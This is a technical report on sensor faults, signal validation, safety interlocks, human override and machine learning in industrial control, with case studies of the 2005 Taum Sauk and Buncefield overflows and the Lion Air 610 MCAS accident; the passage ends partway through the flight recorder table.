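# Human override and sensor checking in industrial control systems that use machine learning

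## How an automated plant measures, acts and hands over to people

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and valves that keeps a physical process, such as the filling of a tank or the heating of a reactor, close to the state its owners want. Refineries, power stations, waterworks and large buildings depend on such systems, which run without human intervention for most of the day. The equipment acts on sensor readings, so a wrong reading can cause it to do damage even when everything else works correctly, and the damage can continue while an operator tries to correct the problem. Engineers defend against this by testing readings before anything acts on them and by giving people and separate safety equipment the power to stop the controller. Both defences are much older than machine learning, which some plants now use to advise operators, choose targets, move valves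 or check the sensors.

### One tank, one sensor, one valve

A tank whose level a valve holds steady is enough to show the problem. Wen (2023), in *Risk Identification and Assessment of Human-Machine Conflict*, simulates one that is 1 m high. A valve lets liquid in, an outlet drains it, and the setpoint (the target value the controller tries to hold) is 0.50 m. The level h obeys

C · dh/dt = b·u − a·√h

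where C is the tank's cross-section, u is the valve opening from 0 to 1, and a and b are constants for the outlet and inlet. Outflow grows with the square root of the level because deeper liquid pushes harder on the outlet. In Wen's tank a half-open valve balances the outflow at 0.50 m.

The sensor measures the level and sends a number to the controller. The controller subtracts that number from the setpoint, then opens the valve a little if the result is positive or closes it if the result is negative. Most industrial controllers also add up the error over time, so even a small error keeps moving the valve until the error is gone. Then the loop repeats.

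If the sensor reads 0.30 m too low, the controller receives 0.20 m when the true level is 0.50 m, and it correctly opens the valve. The level rises until the reading reaches the setpoint of 0.50 m. The true level is then 0.80 m, but the operator's screen shows a tank exactly on target. With an error of 0.60 m, the reading could not reach the setpoint until the liquid stood at 1.10 m, which is above the rim. The tank overflows at a reading of 0.40 m, with the valve still open. The outlet cannot prevent this, because on Wen's figures a wide-open valve admits about 1.4 times what the outlet can drain from a full tank. An operator who shuts the valve by hand and then returns the loop to automatic will see it open again.

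Wen lists six common sensor faults. In the table, r(t) is the sensor's reading at time t, and x(t) is what a fault-free sensor would have read then.

| Fault | Formula | What happens to the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Short circuit | r(t) = 0 | It appears empty, so the valve opens fully |
| Open circuit | r(t) = ∞ | It appears overfull, so the valve shuts and the tank drains |
| Stuck | r(t) = x(t₀) | The reading keeps its value from time t₀; the valve creeps fully open or fully shut |
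| Bias | r(t) = x(t) + Δ | The level settles wrong by the constant Δ |
| Random error (Wen's "cyclic") | r(t) = x(t) + e | The valve jitters around roughly the right position |
| Drift | r(t) = x(t) + e(t) | The level creeps away while the reading stays on target |

Drift is the worst of these for a person watching a screen, because the controller hides it. Suppose the reading drifts downward by 1 cm an hour. The controller raises the liquid to compensate, so the recorded level stays at 0.50 m while the true level rises, and after fifty hours the liquid reaches the rim. The only visible sign is the valve, which has gradually opened from 50% to about 71% to match the growing outflow. Anyone who compared the valve opening with the recorded level would see that a tank recorded as half full was draining as fast as a full one. Engineers use the term "residual" for such a gap between a reading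 and the value expected from a model or other sensors.

### How often sensors are to blame

The best-known public count of sensor-related accidents is in the French Ministry of Ecology's *Accident Analysis of Industrial Automation*, which draws on ARIA, the ministry's database of industrial accidents. Out of 20,329 accidents at French sites up to the end of 2011, it identifies 640 that a sensor, or the lack of one, caused or made worse. It then focuses on the 345 that occurred in four heavily automated sectors: chemicals and pharmaceuticals, food processing, refining, and metallurgy. In 150 of those (43%), the site had no suitable sensor. In chemicals and refining, more than a fifth of the accidents with a faulty sensor involved false readings from drift or poor calibration. About two thirds of the malfunctions with a known cause had human or organisational causes, such as skipped cleaning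 and bad connections.

The same study cites OREDA, a reliability database covering ten international petroleum groups. Between 1981 and 2009, sensors accounted for 42% of the malfunctions in those companies' automatic control and safety systems. Actuators, the valves and other moving parts that carry out the system's commands, accounted for 50%, and the control logic for 8%.

These figures do not show how likely a sensor is to fail. ARIA starts from accidents, so it has no record of the sensors that worked or the faults that somebody caught in time, and nobody can calculate a failure rate without those. The ministry warns that some sectors report more fully than others and that nuclear sites report elsewhere. The yearly number of sensor accidents in the four sectors doubled between 1992–1999 and 2000–2008, which might mean worse sensors, more sensors or better reporting. OREDA records reliability,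 but its 42% is a share of malfunctions in one industry, and most of those malfunctions may have hurt nobody. Neither source gives separate figures for plants that use machine learning.

### Testing a reading before acting on it

Signal validation tests whether a reading is believable before a controller or a person acts on it. The simplest tests need only the signal and some knowledge of the tank. They have standard names in other fields too. For water levels at sea, the US ocean-observing programme, IOOS (2021), requires a gross range test, strongly recommends spike and rate-of-change tests, and also lists a flat-line test.

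A range check rejects values that cannot exist, such as a level of 7 m in a 1 m tank. Instrument makers help it along by sending readings as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps, with 4 standing for empty. A cut wire carries no current, so the receiving equipment can tell a dead sensor from an empty tank. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists this among its protections against failure. (The zero and infinity in the table are idealisations; which way a broken wire reads depends on the wiring.)

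The level in a tank cannot rise faster than the full inflow divided by the tank's area, so a rate-of-change check flags any reading that does. This catches a bias that starts suddenly. A frozen-value check looks for readings that don't vary. Real liquid ripples, so a reading that stays identical to the last digit for ten minutes suggests a stuck sensor, although too short a window will raise false alarms on a calm tank. A missing-data check raises a flag when no new value arrives on time. None of these checks catches a drift of 1 cm an hour, so plants also compare sensors with one another and with models.

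*CPSLint* (Odyurt, Sayilir and colleagues, 2026) applies such rules through a small programming language for plant specialists who are not programmers. One line can declare that a column of data holds voltages, that valid values lie within 0.1 of 5 volts, and that the average of the other values should fill any gap. The software turns these declarations into a Python script, which blanks every out-of-range cell and fills the gaps. It can also sort rows that arrived out of order. To test it, the team took electrical measurements from a small computer and corrupted 0.5% of the data in blocks of ten rows. Missing rows were the difficult case, because the file does not mark where a row should have been and the only clue may be an odd jump in the timestamps. The language's listed features do not include rate-of-change or frozen-value checks.

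CPSLint cleans recorded data for machine learning, and its repairs would be risky in a live loop. Filling a gap with the last valid value reproduces the stuck fault in the table. Filling it with the average could give the controller a steady 0.50 m regardless of the tank's actual level. Interpolation needs the next reading, which has not arrived yet. In live protection systems, according to HSE, a detected fault may instead trigger an alarm, shut down the equipment, or remove the faulty sensor from a voting group.

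### The layers behind the controller

No plant with a serious hazard relies on the control loop alone. The distributed control system (DCS), the plant-wide computer system through which operators work, handles ordinary control. Alarms and the operators who answer them form the next layer. The third layer is the safety instrumented system, a set of sensors, logic and valves kept separate from ordinary control and used only to bring the plant to a safe state. It acts through trips, which shut equipment down when a reading passes a safe limit, and interlocks, which block an action while a stated condition holds. An interlock on our tank might stop the inlet valve from opening when the level is above 0.90 m, whether the command came from the controller or a person. The last layer consists of physical devices that need no signal, such as relief valves and the walled basins (bunds) that catch a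 spill.

HSE gives rough failure rates for the layers. No one may claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about once in eleven years. An operator typically fails to take the correct action once in ten demands, and once in a hundred at best. If the operator catches nine failures in ten, an overflow should happen about once in 110 years. Adding a trip that fails once in a hundred demands extends that to 11,000 years.

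That arithmetic assumes that the layers fail independently, which is not true if they share a sensor. If the high-level alarm uses the same sensor as the controller, the drifting tank described above will never set it off. One cause has then disabled two layers, which is called a common-cause failure. HSE therefore asks that protection be sufficiently independent of control, and suggests comparing the protective system's reading with the controller's, which is the simplest form of residual check.

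A separate sensor doesn't prevent an accident if people ignore its alarm. On 18 January 2009, staff at a French refinery were filling a petrol tank whose gauge read about 4 m low, a fault they had known about for eight days. At 2:23 pm the tank's floating roof touched a mechanical switch and set off the high-level alarm in the control room. The gauge showed only 10.04 m, well below the high-level mark of 14.6 m, and filling continued. At 4:45 pm the gauge reading stopped changing at 11.135 m, and a plausibility check triggered an error message because the level of a filling tank should not be constant. A technician went to look and found petrol in the basin. The French Ministry of Ecology puts the spill at 10 cubic metres and the damage to the roof at €100,000. The independent alarm and the plausibility check had both worked, but the procedure left it to staff to stop the pumps, and they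 relied on the gauge.

### Override and bypass

An operator who distrusts a controller can override it, which means replacing, limiting or stopping its commands. On the tank, the operator usually does this by switching the loop to manual and setting the valve by hand. The interlock at 0.90 m and the trip behind it stay active, and they now guard against the operator's mistakes as well. Overriding helps only if the operator has better information than the controller, for example from a second gauge or a colleague beside the tank. Even then, the operator and the controller may act against each other, which Wen calls an action conflict.

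Bypassing an interlock differs from overriding the controller, because a bypass leaves the controller running and removes the protection. Plant staff often call both an "override", and HSE's own guidance puts bypasses under "override management". There are legitimate reasons for a bypass, mostly testing and repair, and HSE asks for authorisation, a record, monitoring and rules for resetting it. The danger is that bypassing becomes routine, as it did at a Bayer CropScience pesticide plant before an explosion in August 2008. A vessel there called the residue treater had an inadequate heater, and interlocks kept methomyl, a highly reactive chemical, out of the vessel until it was hot enough. According to the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), operators bypassed the interlocks to cope with the heater, and managers and engineers had long known of the practice. On the night of the explosion, the operators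 also failed to fill the vessel with solvent before adding the methomyl. CSB found that once the concentrated methomyl began to react, nobody could stop it.

How much a person can do also depends on when they can intervene. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each automatic action before it happens. This works for a daily change of target but not for a valve that moves every second. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Most automated plants already run this way, but HSE's one-in-ten failure figure is a reason not to rely too heavily on the person watching.

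### Where machine learning comes in

A learned model can sit at several points in a control loop, and *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) surveys both the sensing and the control side. The model can recommend a change and leave the decision to an operator. It can send setpoints to an ordinary controller, which still moves the valve. The DCS can then refuse any target outside, say, 0.40 to 0.70 m, though this limit does nothing about a false reading. The model can also command the valve directly, with no ordinary controller in between. Or it can leave control alone and check the sensors, by predicting what each should read and flagging large residuals.

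For a long time, learning systems rarely controlled equipment directly. HSE's guidance, which dates from when parts of the main international safety standard were still in draft, says that learning systems used this way "should be considered novel". *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with partners in several countries, treats machine learning as already established. Its examples include small pre-trained models inside local controllers, models that check DCS data for early signs of equipment trouble, and models that advise operators across a whole site. It urges caution where AI directly influences control, because problems can escalate before operators notice them.

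In all four uses, a learned model may respond unpredictably to unfamiliar readings. The tank's ordinary controller does not have this weakness: if it receives a false zero, it opens the valve, which is wrong but fully predictable from its formula. A learned model is a function fitted to past data, which constrain its output where they include many similar readings. Far from those readings, the output has few constraints and may be anything. CISA lists this risk as "model drift", a loss of accuracy when new data differ from the training data or the process itself changes. Model drift is different from sensor drift, though sensor drift can cause it. Models are likely to be less reliable during start-ups, shutdowns and repairs, which fill few hours of a plant's records. In its second volume, the French Ministry of Ecology examined 325 accidents involving control logic and control rooms and found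 that over half happened outside normal operation.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for reinforcement learning (machine learning that finds a control rule by trying actions and scoring the results), imitates two such failures. In the first, each reading drops to zero at random, with a probability of up to 80% at the highest severity, so the controller receives combinations of values it has rarely encountered. The second shuffles some signals in time, so each value remains plausible but may not fit with the others. For example, a tank's level might read half full while the outflow is that of a full tank. A range check would pass both numbers, so detecting the mismatch requires a check based on how level and outflow depend on each other.

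## Two overflows in 2005: the Taum Sauk reservoir and the Buncefield fuel tank

A petrol tank at Buncefield, in Hertfordshire, England, overflowed on 11 December 2005, and a hydroelectric reservoir at Taum Sauk, Missouri, overflowed three days later. Neither site used machine learning. Each had a level gauge that read too low and a separate backup sensor that should have stopped the filling, but neither backup did.

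### A reservoir whose sensors moved

Taum Sauk stores energy by pumping water up a mountain, usually at night, and letting it run back through turbines by day. In 2005 the upper reservoir was a ring of piled rock 2 km long with a 3 m concrete wall on top. It had no spillway, so the only way to prevent an overflow was to stop the pumps in time. The owner, AmerenUE, ran the pumps remotely from a control centre at another dam.

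In autumn 2004 the company lined the reservoir with plastic sheeting and replaced the level instruments. Three pressure sensors were now near the bottom, all in one plastic pipe. The pressure gives the depth of water above the sensor, and the controller adds that depth to the sensor's height to get the water level. If the sensor rises by a metre and nobody updates its height in the controller, the calculated water level falls by a metre.

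The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US hydroelectric dams, sent a team to investigate. According to FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006), steel cables held the instrument pipes, and the builders had anchored the cables only at the top and bottom of the slope because the company had not wanted to drill bolts through the new liner. The fasteners between the pipes and cables failed, the pipes bowed sideways, and the sensors rose. Comparing the three sensors could not reveal this, because they all moved together.

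Staff had plenty of warning that the reservoir could overflow. On 25 September 2005 wind drove waves over the wall. Two days later the plant superintendent found calm water about 10 cm from the top of a low stretch of wall, while the instruments showed the normal full level. Staff removed one disagreeing sensor from the average and added 12 cm to the average of the rest. In early October they found the bent pipes, realised that the readings were low, and lowered the pumps' shut-off level by 61 cm. The permanent repair needed a diver and low water, and was postponed until the following spring. An Ameren vice president later said that managers had thought the temporary fixes were enough, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Documents show Ameren's new dam safety chief didn't report problems*. But the error was still growing, so a fixed allowance could not keep covering it, and staff checked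 the true level by eye once a week.

At 11:20 pm on 13 December, while both pumps were running, the level reading fell 46 cm in a minute. Twenty minutes later it was only 35 cm higher than before the fall, though the pumps should have added about 90 cm. The control system recorded and displayed the rate of rise but had no alarm for an implausible rate. FERC found that the reading had stalled in a similar way two days earlier, when it rose 5 cm in twenty minutes of pumping at full power.

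A second gauge, which measured pressure in the pipe at the power station, might also have exposed the error. Hendron, Ehasz and Paul (2006), in *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach*, the report of an independent panel appointed by FERC, compared it with the reservoir sensors while the pumps were off. On the morning of 13 December, almost a day before the breach, the two disagreed by 1.28 m. Using that difference to trigger an alarm would have taken some care, because the power station gauge was less precise, pumping disturbed it, and its disagreement with the reservoir sensors had widened during the summer as the water warmed. Even so, FERC's comparison shows distinct jumps on 2 and 13 December, which a slow seasonal change doesn't explain.

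The controller stopped one pump at about 4:40 am on the 14th. At 5:15 an operator stopped the other by hand, following instructions to shut down just before the automatic limit. The screen showed the water a metre below the lowest part of the wall, but it was already flowing over. The operator's only measure of the level was the same false reading that the controller used. All but one of the operators the panel interviewed said they had never seen anything unusual on their level graphs.

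### Backup probes above the top of the wall

The backup system had two metal probes, which hung near the top of the reservoir in a separate pipe. Water touching either probe would complete an electrical circuit and stop the pumps. This was a good idea because the probes worked on a different principle from the pressure sensors and had their own wiring, but they were set at the wrong height.

| | Feet above sea level | Compared with the lowest wall panel |
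|---|---|---|
| Top of the wall beside the probes | 1598.0 | 31 cm above |
| Peak water level (estimate) | 1597.7 | 22 cm above |
| Upper probe, December 2005 | 1597.67 | 21 cm above |
| Lower probe, December 2005 | 1597.4 | 12 cm above |
| Lowest wall panel | 1596.99 | 0 |
| Upper probe, as first installed | 1596.2 | 24 cm below |
| Lower probe, as first installed | 1596.0 | 30 cm below |
| Normal stop for the last pump, until October 2005 | 1596.0 | 30 cm below |
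| Stop for the last pump, from October 2005 | 1594.0 | 91 cm below |
| Reading when the last pump stopped | 1593.7 | 100 cm below |

The rock had settled unevenly over forty years, so the wall was no longer level. Both probe tips were below the top of the wall beside them, but 33 wall panels elsewhere were lower than the upper probe. The uneven height was easy to miss. An AmerenUE e-mail from October 2005 argued that the lower probe, 7 inches below the top of the wall, should have reacted on 27 September, when the water was 4 inches below the top. Those distances were apparently measured at two different stretches of wall, one about a foot higher than the other.

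Nobody has established who raised the probes. Managers acknowledged to the highway patrol that someone had moved them, but no one admitted to knowing who, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Regulators reopen Taum Sauk investigation*. The October e-mail suggests a motive, since its writer thought staff had chosen the heights so that ordinary waves "wouldn't cause nuisance trips".

The higher water level made those nuisance trips almost inevitable. Before the relining, the company had kept the water at least 61 cm below the lowest part of the wall. Afterwards it filled the reservoir to within 30 cm, exactly the height of the lower probe. The pressure sensors alone could be off by 18 cm even when everything was working. This left very little room to place a backup probe above the waves but below the top of the wall.

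The company's engineering contractor also changed the trip logic. At first, either probe could stop the pumps. In December 2004, after false trips, the contractor's programmer added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for sixty seconds. In February 2005 the programmer required both probes to be wet. The purpose was to prevent false trips from another pair of probes at the bottom of the reservoir, and the programmer told investigators that the upper pair had probably been changed too for consistency. A later mistake in a variable name disconnected pump 2 from the probes, although pump 2 had already stopped on the night of the breach. FERC found no formal procedure for testing changes to the program.

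The height of the probes mattered more than the shutdown logic. FERC calculates that if either probe could have triggered a shutdown, as in the original design, with a ten-second delay, the lower probe would have stopped the last pump and kept about 9 cm of water from going over the wall. But the water would already have been 12 cm above the lowest panel by then, and Hendron and colleagues judged that the steep, erodible rock had no margin for any overtopping.

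The breach grew to 200 m wide. About 5.4 million cubic metres of water left the reservoir within 25 minutes, at a peak flow of 7,700 cubic metres a second, nine times the flow assumed in the emergency plan. AmerenUE had scheduled its annual emergency drill for the same day. The flood destroyed a state park superintendent's home and injured the family of five, but nobody died, according to Courthouse News. A lower reservoir caught most of the water.

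### The petrol tank at Buncefield

Tank 912 at the Buncefield depot could hold 6 million litres. It had a gauge that measured the petrol level and an independent high-level switch that was supposed to close the incoming pipelines. The fullest public account is *Buncefield*, by the COMAH Competent Authority, through which HSE and the Environment Agency jointly regulate Britain's major-hazard sites.

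Petrol began flowing into the tank at 6:50 pm on 10 December. At 3:05 am the gauge stuck, and the recorded level stopped changing while the tank kept filling. Three alarms, called "user high", "high" and "high-high", took their values from this gauge, so none of them could sound. The supervisors normally relied on these alarms to know when to act.

The supervisors had little else to warn them. One screen served all the tanks, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of windows. People elsewhere controlled the flow in the pipeline filling the tank. The supervisors had no direct display of that flow, and nobody told them when it rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour shortly before the explosion. The screen had a red emergency stop button, but no one had ever connected it to the valves, and several supervisors didn't know that.

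The gauge had stuck fourteen times since the end of August. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle, and sometimes called in the maintenance contractor, Motherwell Control Systems. Nobody found the cause, and staff did not record every failure. Howard (2013), in *The Buncefield Incident*, points out that nobody seems to have suggested replacing the gauge head. Newer versions of the gauging software could raise an alarm when the level did not match the filling data, but the depot had not upgraded.

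The switch should have prevented the overflow despite these problems. When the tank's floating deck rose far enough, it would lift a hanging weight, which moved a magnet and triggered the shutdown. A lever on the outside let staff test the circuit without filling the tank. Raising the lever simulated a full tank, and returning it to horizontal put the switch back into service. The lever could also drop below horizontal, a position intended for tanks where the switch detected low levels. On Tank 912 that position disabled the switch. A padlock was supposed to hold the lever horizontal, but the manufacturer, TAV Engineering, had not explained its purpose, and Motherwell's staff thought it was there to prevent tampering and didn't fit it. Without the padlock, the lever could drop after a successful test and leave the tank unprotected.

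Petrol began spilling from the roof vents at 5:37 am. In the still air it formed a vapour cloud about 360 m across. At 6:01 someone pressed the fire alarm, which also started a water pump, and a spark from the pump probably ignited the cloud. The explosion injured over 40 people and killed nobody, largely because it was early on a Sunday. The fire burned for five days and engulfed more than twenty tanks. Fuel and firefighting chemicals leaked through the surrounding walls and reached the chalk aquifer below. The courts convicted five companies, which had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*.

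### How often a working backup fails

Engineers rate an interlock or trip by its average probability of failure on demand, which is the chance that it fails to act when it is needed. The dangerous failures are the ones nobody notices until the next test or emergency. A proof test is a deliberate check for these failures.

Suppose a sensor fails silently at an average rate of L per year, and staff test it every T years, repairing whatever they find. Shortly after a test it almost certainly works. At time t after the test, the chance that it has failed is about Lt, as long as that number is small. Averaging over the whole interval gives

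(1/T) ∫₀ᵀ Lt dt = LT/2

With two sensors, the chance of losing protection depends heavily on the voting rule, which sets how many must agree before the system acts. If either can cause a trip (one out of two, or 1oo2), protection is lost only when both have failed. The chance of that at time t is (Lt)², and its average between tests is (LT)²/3. Squaring the single-sensor average would give (LT)²/4, which is too low because both sensors are least reliable at the same time, just before a test. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *PFD formulas in IEC 61508*, derive the factor of 1/3 from the average time of T/3 between the second sensor's failure and the test that reveals it.

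If both sensors must agree (2oo2), one failure is enough to prevent a trip. The chance of that at time t is about 2Lt, which averages LT, twice the average for a single sensor. With three sensors, any two of which can cause a trip (2oo3), protection is lost when any of the three pairs has failed. The chance of that is about 3(Lt)², which averages (LT)².

If a sensor fails silently once in fifty years (L = 0.02) and is tested yearly (T = 1), the averages are 0.01 for one sensor, 0.00013 for 1oo2, 0.02 for 2oo2 and 0.0004 for 2oo3. On these figures, adding a second sensor that can act alone cuts the backup's average by a factor of 75.

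That improvement depends on the sensors failing separately. The same dirt, wrong calibration or technician can disable both at once. Groot (2025), in *Simplified formulae for complex architectures*, accounts for these common-cause failures by assuming they make up a fixed fraction of all silent failures. Each one disables the whole group, so it is treated like the failure of a single sensor. If the fraction is 10%, common causes contribute 0.1 × LT/2, or 0.001. The 1oo2 design then fails about 0.0011 of the time, with nine tenths of that due to common causes. For 2oo3 the total is about 0.0013, with three quarters due to common causes. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring either number below 0.001, but using different kinds of sensor in different places might.

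The 2oo2 design improves slightly, from 0.02 to 0.019. The improvement is real, though it looks like an error, and an engineer with a four-out-of-four design asked the safety consultancy exida about the same effect. When any single failure is already enough to prevent a trip, one shared failure does no more harm than one separate failure, and it replaces two separate failures.

### The price of false trips

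Requiring two sensors to agree before a shutdown makes the shutdown less reliable. Plants do it because a faulty sensor can also shut down equipment that is running safely. These false trips interrupt production and can strain machinery, and operators who see enough of them stop taking trips seriously.

Suppose each sensor causes a false trip once in ten years, and staff need a day to repair it. With 1oo2, either of the two sensors can stop the plant, so a false trip happens once in five years. With 2oo2, a false trip happens only if the second sensor fails falsely during the day the first is awaiting repair. If S is each sensor's false-trip rate and R is the repair time, the rate is 2S²R, or about once in 18,000 years. With 2oo3, any of three pairs can cause a false trip, so the rate is 6S²R, or about once in 6,000 years. These figures assume that someone notices the first false signal and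 fixes the sensor promptly. GlobalSpec's *Safety Instrumented Systems* states the same assumption for its own formulas.

| What causes a trip | Failure on demand | Separate failures only | With 10% common cause | False trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor (1oo1) | LT/2 | 0.01 | 0.01 | Once in 10 years |
| Either of two (1oo2) | (LT)²/3 | 0.00013 | 0.0011 | Once in 5 years |
| Both of two (2oo2) | LT | 0.02 | 0.019 | Once in 18,000 years |
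| Any two of three (2oo3) | (LT)² | 0.0004 | 0.0013 | Once in 6,000 years |

The last row shows why plants that can afford it install three sensors. With only two, a plant must accept either a higher chance that the backup fails when needed or more false trips. At Taum Sauk the programmer changed the backup from the arrangement in the second row to the one in the third. On these illustrative figures, that made it about 17 times more likely to fail when needed, but with far fewer false trips. Even that benefit is doubtful, because false trips can have common causes too. The two upper probes hung only about 8 cm apart in height, so one wave could wet both.

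Safety standards sort these probabilities into four safety integrity levels (SIL), each ten times stricter than the last. For equipment that rarely has to act, SIL 1 covers failure probabilities from 0.1 down to 0.01, SIL 2 from 0.01 to 0.001, and so on. The 1oo2 and 2oo3 designs would reach SIL 3 if only separate failures counted, but including common-cause failures lowers them to SIL 2. The standards also set requirements for design and management, so a low failure probability is not enough by itself to meet a level.

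### Failures that the formulas leave out

Both Taum Sauk probes worked when investigators tested them after the breach, and the Buncefield switch hadn't worn out. The reliability formulas count only random breakdowns between good tests. Neither accident was caused by such a breakdown, so a calculation for either site could have shown excellent reliability.

One hidden assumption is that the backup has its own sensor. All three alarms at Buncefield used the gauge that had stuck, so their common-cause share was 100% and they gave no more protection than one would have. The switch was the only second sensor. Taum Sauk's probes were independent in this sense, but their trip point was wrongly set above the wall, so their probability of failing to prevent an overflow was 1, however reliable their electronics.

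The formulas also depend on each test finding every fault and leaving the equipment working. In February 2005 contractors tested Taum Sauk's upper probes by lowering them into the water. This showed that a wet probe sent a signal, but not whether rising water would reach the probe before it reached the top of the wall. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes a term for failures that an incomplete test misses. If the yearly test of our single sensor misses a fifth of the silent failures, and those remain for a fifteen-year working life, the average failure probability rises from 0.01 to about 0.04.

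Buncefield's test was incomplete, and it could also leave the switch disabled. If a test has probability p of leaving the equipment switched off until the next test, the average probability of failure on demand is roughly LT/2 + p. If that happens after one test in ten, the result is 0.11, which is too high even for SIL 1. Testing more often reduces LT/2 but not p. A complete test would have ended with a check that the lever was horizontal and locked. For the Taum Sauk probes, it would have included measuring their height against the lowest part of the wall.

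The risk of an overflow also depended on how often the switch was needed. The gauge stuck fourteen times in about fifteen weeks, or about fifty times a year. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of these faults would have gone unnoticed until the tank was full. The switch would then have been needed five times a year, and even a healthy switch that failed once in a hundred demands would have allowed an overflow about every twenty years. The depot was relying on its last automatic protection to make up for a gauge that it should have repaired or replaced.

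### What the investigators asked for

Hendron and colleagues mainly listed causes, but most of the remedies follow from them. They called the missing spillway a very important root cause, because one large enough for both pumps would have safely carried away the excess water whatever the sensors read. They also said the company should have studied its possible measurement errors before filling so close to the top, and criticised the near absence of visual checks. FERC's team suggested that an alarm for impossible rates of rise might have led an operator to investigate. The Missouri Public Service Commission recommended that Ameren put one person in charge of safety at all its power plants, Courthouse News reports. FERC fined the company $15 million.

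The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* (2007) first asks operators and regulators to agree on a common method for setting the SIL of overfill protection at each site. The method should take into account the people living nearby, how reliable the tank gauges are and how closely staff watch them. The report then calls for automatic overfill protection that is physically and electrically separate from the tank gauge, and for reviews of proof testing and of how sites manage changes to equipment. An industry and regulator task group had already recommended better overfill protection, but had not required it to be automatic. The Board also wanted the site receiving fuel to have the final power to stop the flow, which Buncefield's supervisors had lacked for two of their three pipelines.

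The COMAH Competent Authority, writing after the criminal trials, put more weight on management. It asked companies to make sure everyone from senior managers to contractors understands the safety-critical equipment, to respond quickly when it shows signs of failing, and to audit whether staff use the written procedures. TAV redesigned the switch with a pin that stops the lever from dropping below horizontal.

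## Two aircraft whose flight computers acted on false readings

This report covers aircraft as well as reservoirs and fuel tanks because flight recorders let investigators reconstruct, second by second, how automation and crew worked against each other. The flight computers on the Boeing 737 MAX and the Airbus A330 did not use machine learning, but both pushed the nose down because of false readings of the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If that angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

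### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

The 737 MAX has larger engines than its predecessor, mounted higher and farther forward. According to the US aviation regulator, FAA (2020), these engines made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. To correct this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System). At a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser (the small wing at the tail) to push the nose down, so that the pilot had to pull harder on the column. It operated only in manual flight with the wing flaps retracted.

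MCAS moved the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so a full 2.5-degree movement took about nine seconds. The stabiliser's whole range is about 17 degrees. A cockpit scale shows its position in one-degree units, with zero as full nose-down, so an aircraft trimmed at 6 units was fewer than three such movements from full nose-down.

A vane on each side of the nose turns with the airflow and measures the angle of attack, but MCAS used only one at a time. Two flight computers took turns running MCAS from one flight to the next, and each read the vane on its own side.

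*Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), by Indonesia's transport safety committee (KNKT), explains why MCAS kept activating. Each pilot has switches on the control wheel that move the stabiliser electrically, and pressing them interrupted MCAS. Pressing them also reset it, because the designers assumed the pilot would use them to trim the aircraft fully back to balance. If the vane still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS moved the stabiliser again, starting from its current position.

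On other 737s, pulling the column back stops the stabiliser from moving nose-down. Boeing had to disable that safeguard while MCAS was active, because MCAS was meant to work while the pilot was pulling. That left the pilots with two cut-out switches beside the thrust levers, either of which removed power from the stabiliser motor. This stopped MCAS for as long as the switch stayed in the cut-out position, but it also disabled the pilots' electric trim, so they had to move the stabiliser by turning a wheel by hand.

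### Lion Air 610

On 28 October 2018, engineers in Denpasar, Bali, fitted a repaired angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor was miscalibrated, and on the accident flight it read about 21 degrees higher than the one on the right.

The crew that flew the aircraft to Jakarta that evening survived the fault. The captain compared both pilots' displays with the standby instrument, concluded that the left side was wrong, and gave control to the first officer. A third pilot riding in the cockpit pointed out that the aircraft was diving. After three automatic nose-down movements, the captain used the cut-out switches to cut power to the stabiliser. When the captain restored power a few minutes later, the stabiliser started moving again, so the captain cut it off for the rest of the flight.

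After landing, the switches were back in their normal position. In the log, the captain mentioned disagreeing speeds and altitudes and a warning light, but not the cut-out switches or the stick shaker, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. Engineers cleaned an air-pressure line and an electrical connector, and released the aircraft with the bad sensor still in place. The captain also reported electronically that the automatic trim had run the wrong way. Lion Air's safety department acknowledged that report at about 8:30 the next morning, two hours after the aircraft had crashed.

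On that next flight, Lion Air 610, MCAS first acted when the flaps retracted, moving the stabiliser from 6.1 to 3.8 units in ten seconds. The captain asked for the flaps to be extended again, and their extension disabled MCAS for nearly three minutes, though nothing in KNKT's account suggests the crew knew why the trouble had eased. They then retracted the flaps without recorded discussion. Over the next five and a quarter minutes, MCAS activated 21 times. The crew, mostly the captain, trimmed back each time and kept the stabiliser between about 4.5 and 6.3 units. Meanwhile, the stick shaker was vibrating, air traffic control kept giving new headings, and the first officer was searching for and then reading the checklist for unreliable airspeed.

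At 23:30:48, in the universal time that the recorder used, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer trimmed up for three seconds, which brought the stabiliser to 5.4 units. The recorder then shows this:

| Time | Stabiliser command | Duration | Position afterwards | First officer's pull on the column |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23:31:00 | Automatic, nose down | 8 s | 3.4 | |
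| 23:31:08 | First officer, nose up | 1 s | 3.5 | |
| 23:31:15 | Automatic, nose down | 3 s | | |
| 23:31:17 | First officer, nose up | 1 s | 2.9 | 29 kg |
| 23:31:19 | First officer, nose up | 4 s | 3.4 | |
| 23:31:27 | Automatic, nose down | 8 s | 1.3 | 37 kg |
| 23:31:36 | First officer, nose up | 2 s | 1.3 | |
| 23:31:43 | Automatic, nose down | 4 s | 0.3 | 42 kg |
| 23:31:46 | First officer, nose up | 2 s | | |
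| 23:31:53 | Automatic, nose down | Until the recording ended | | |

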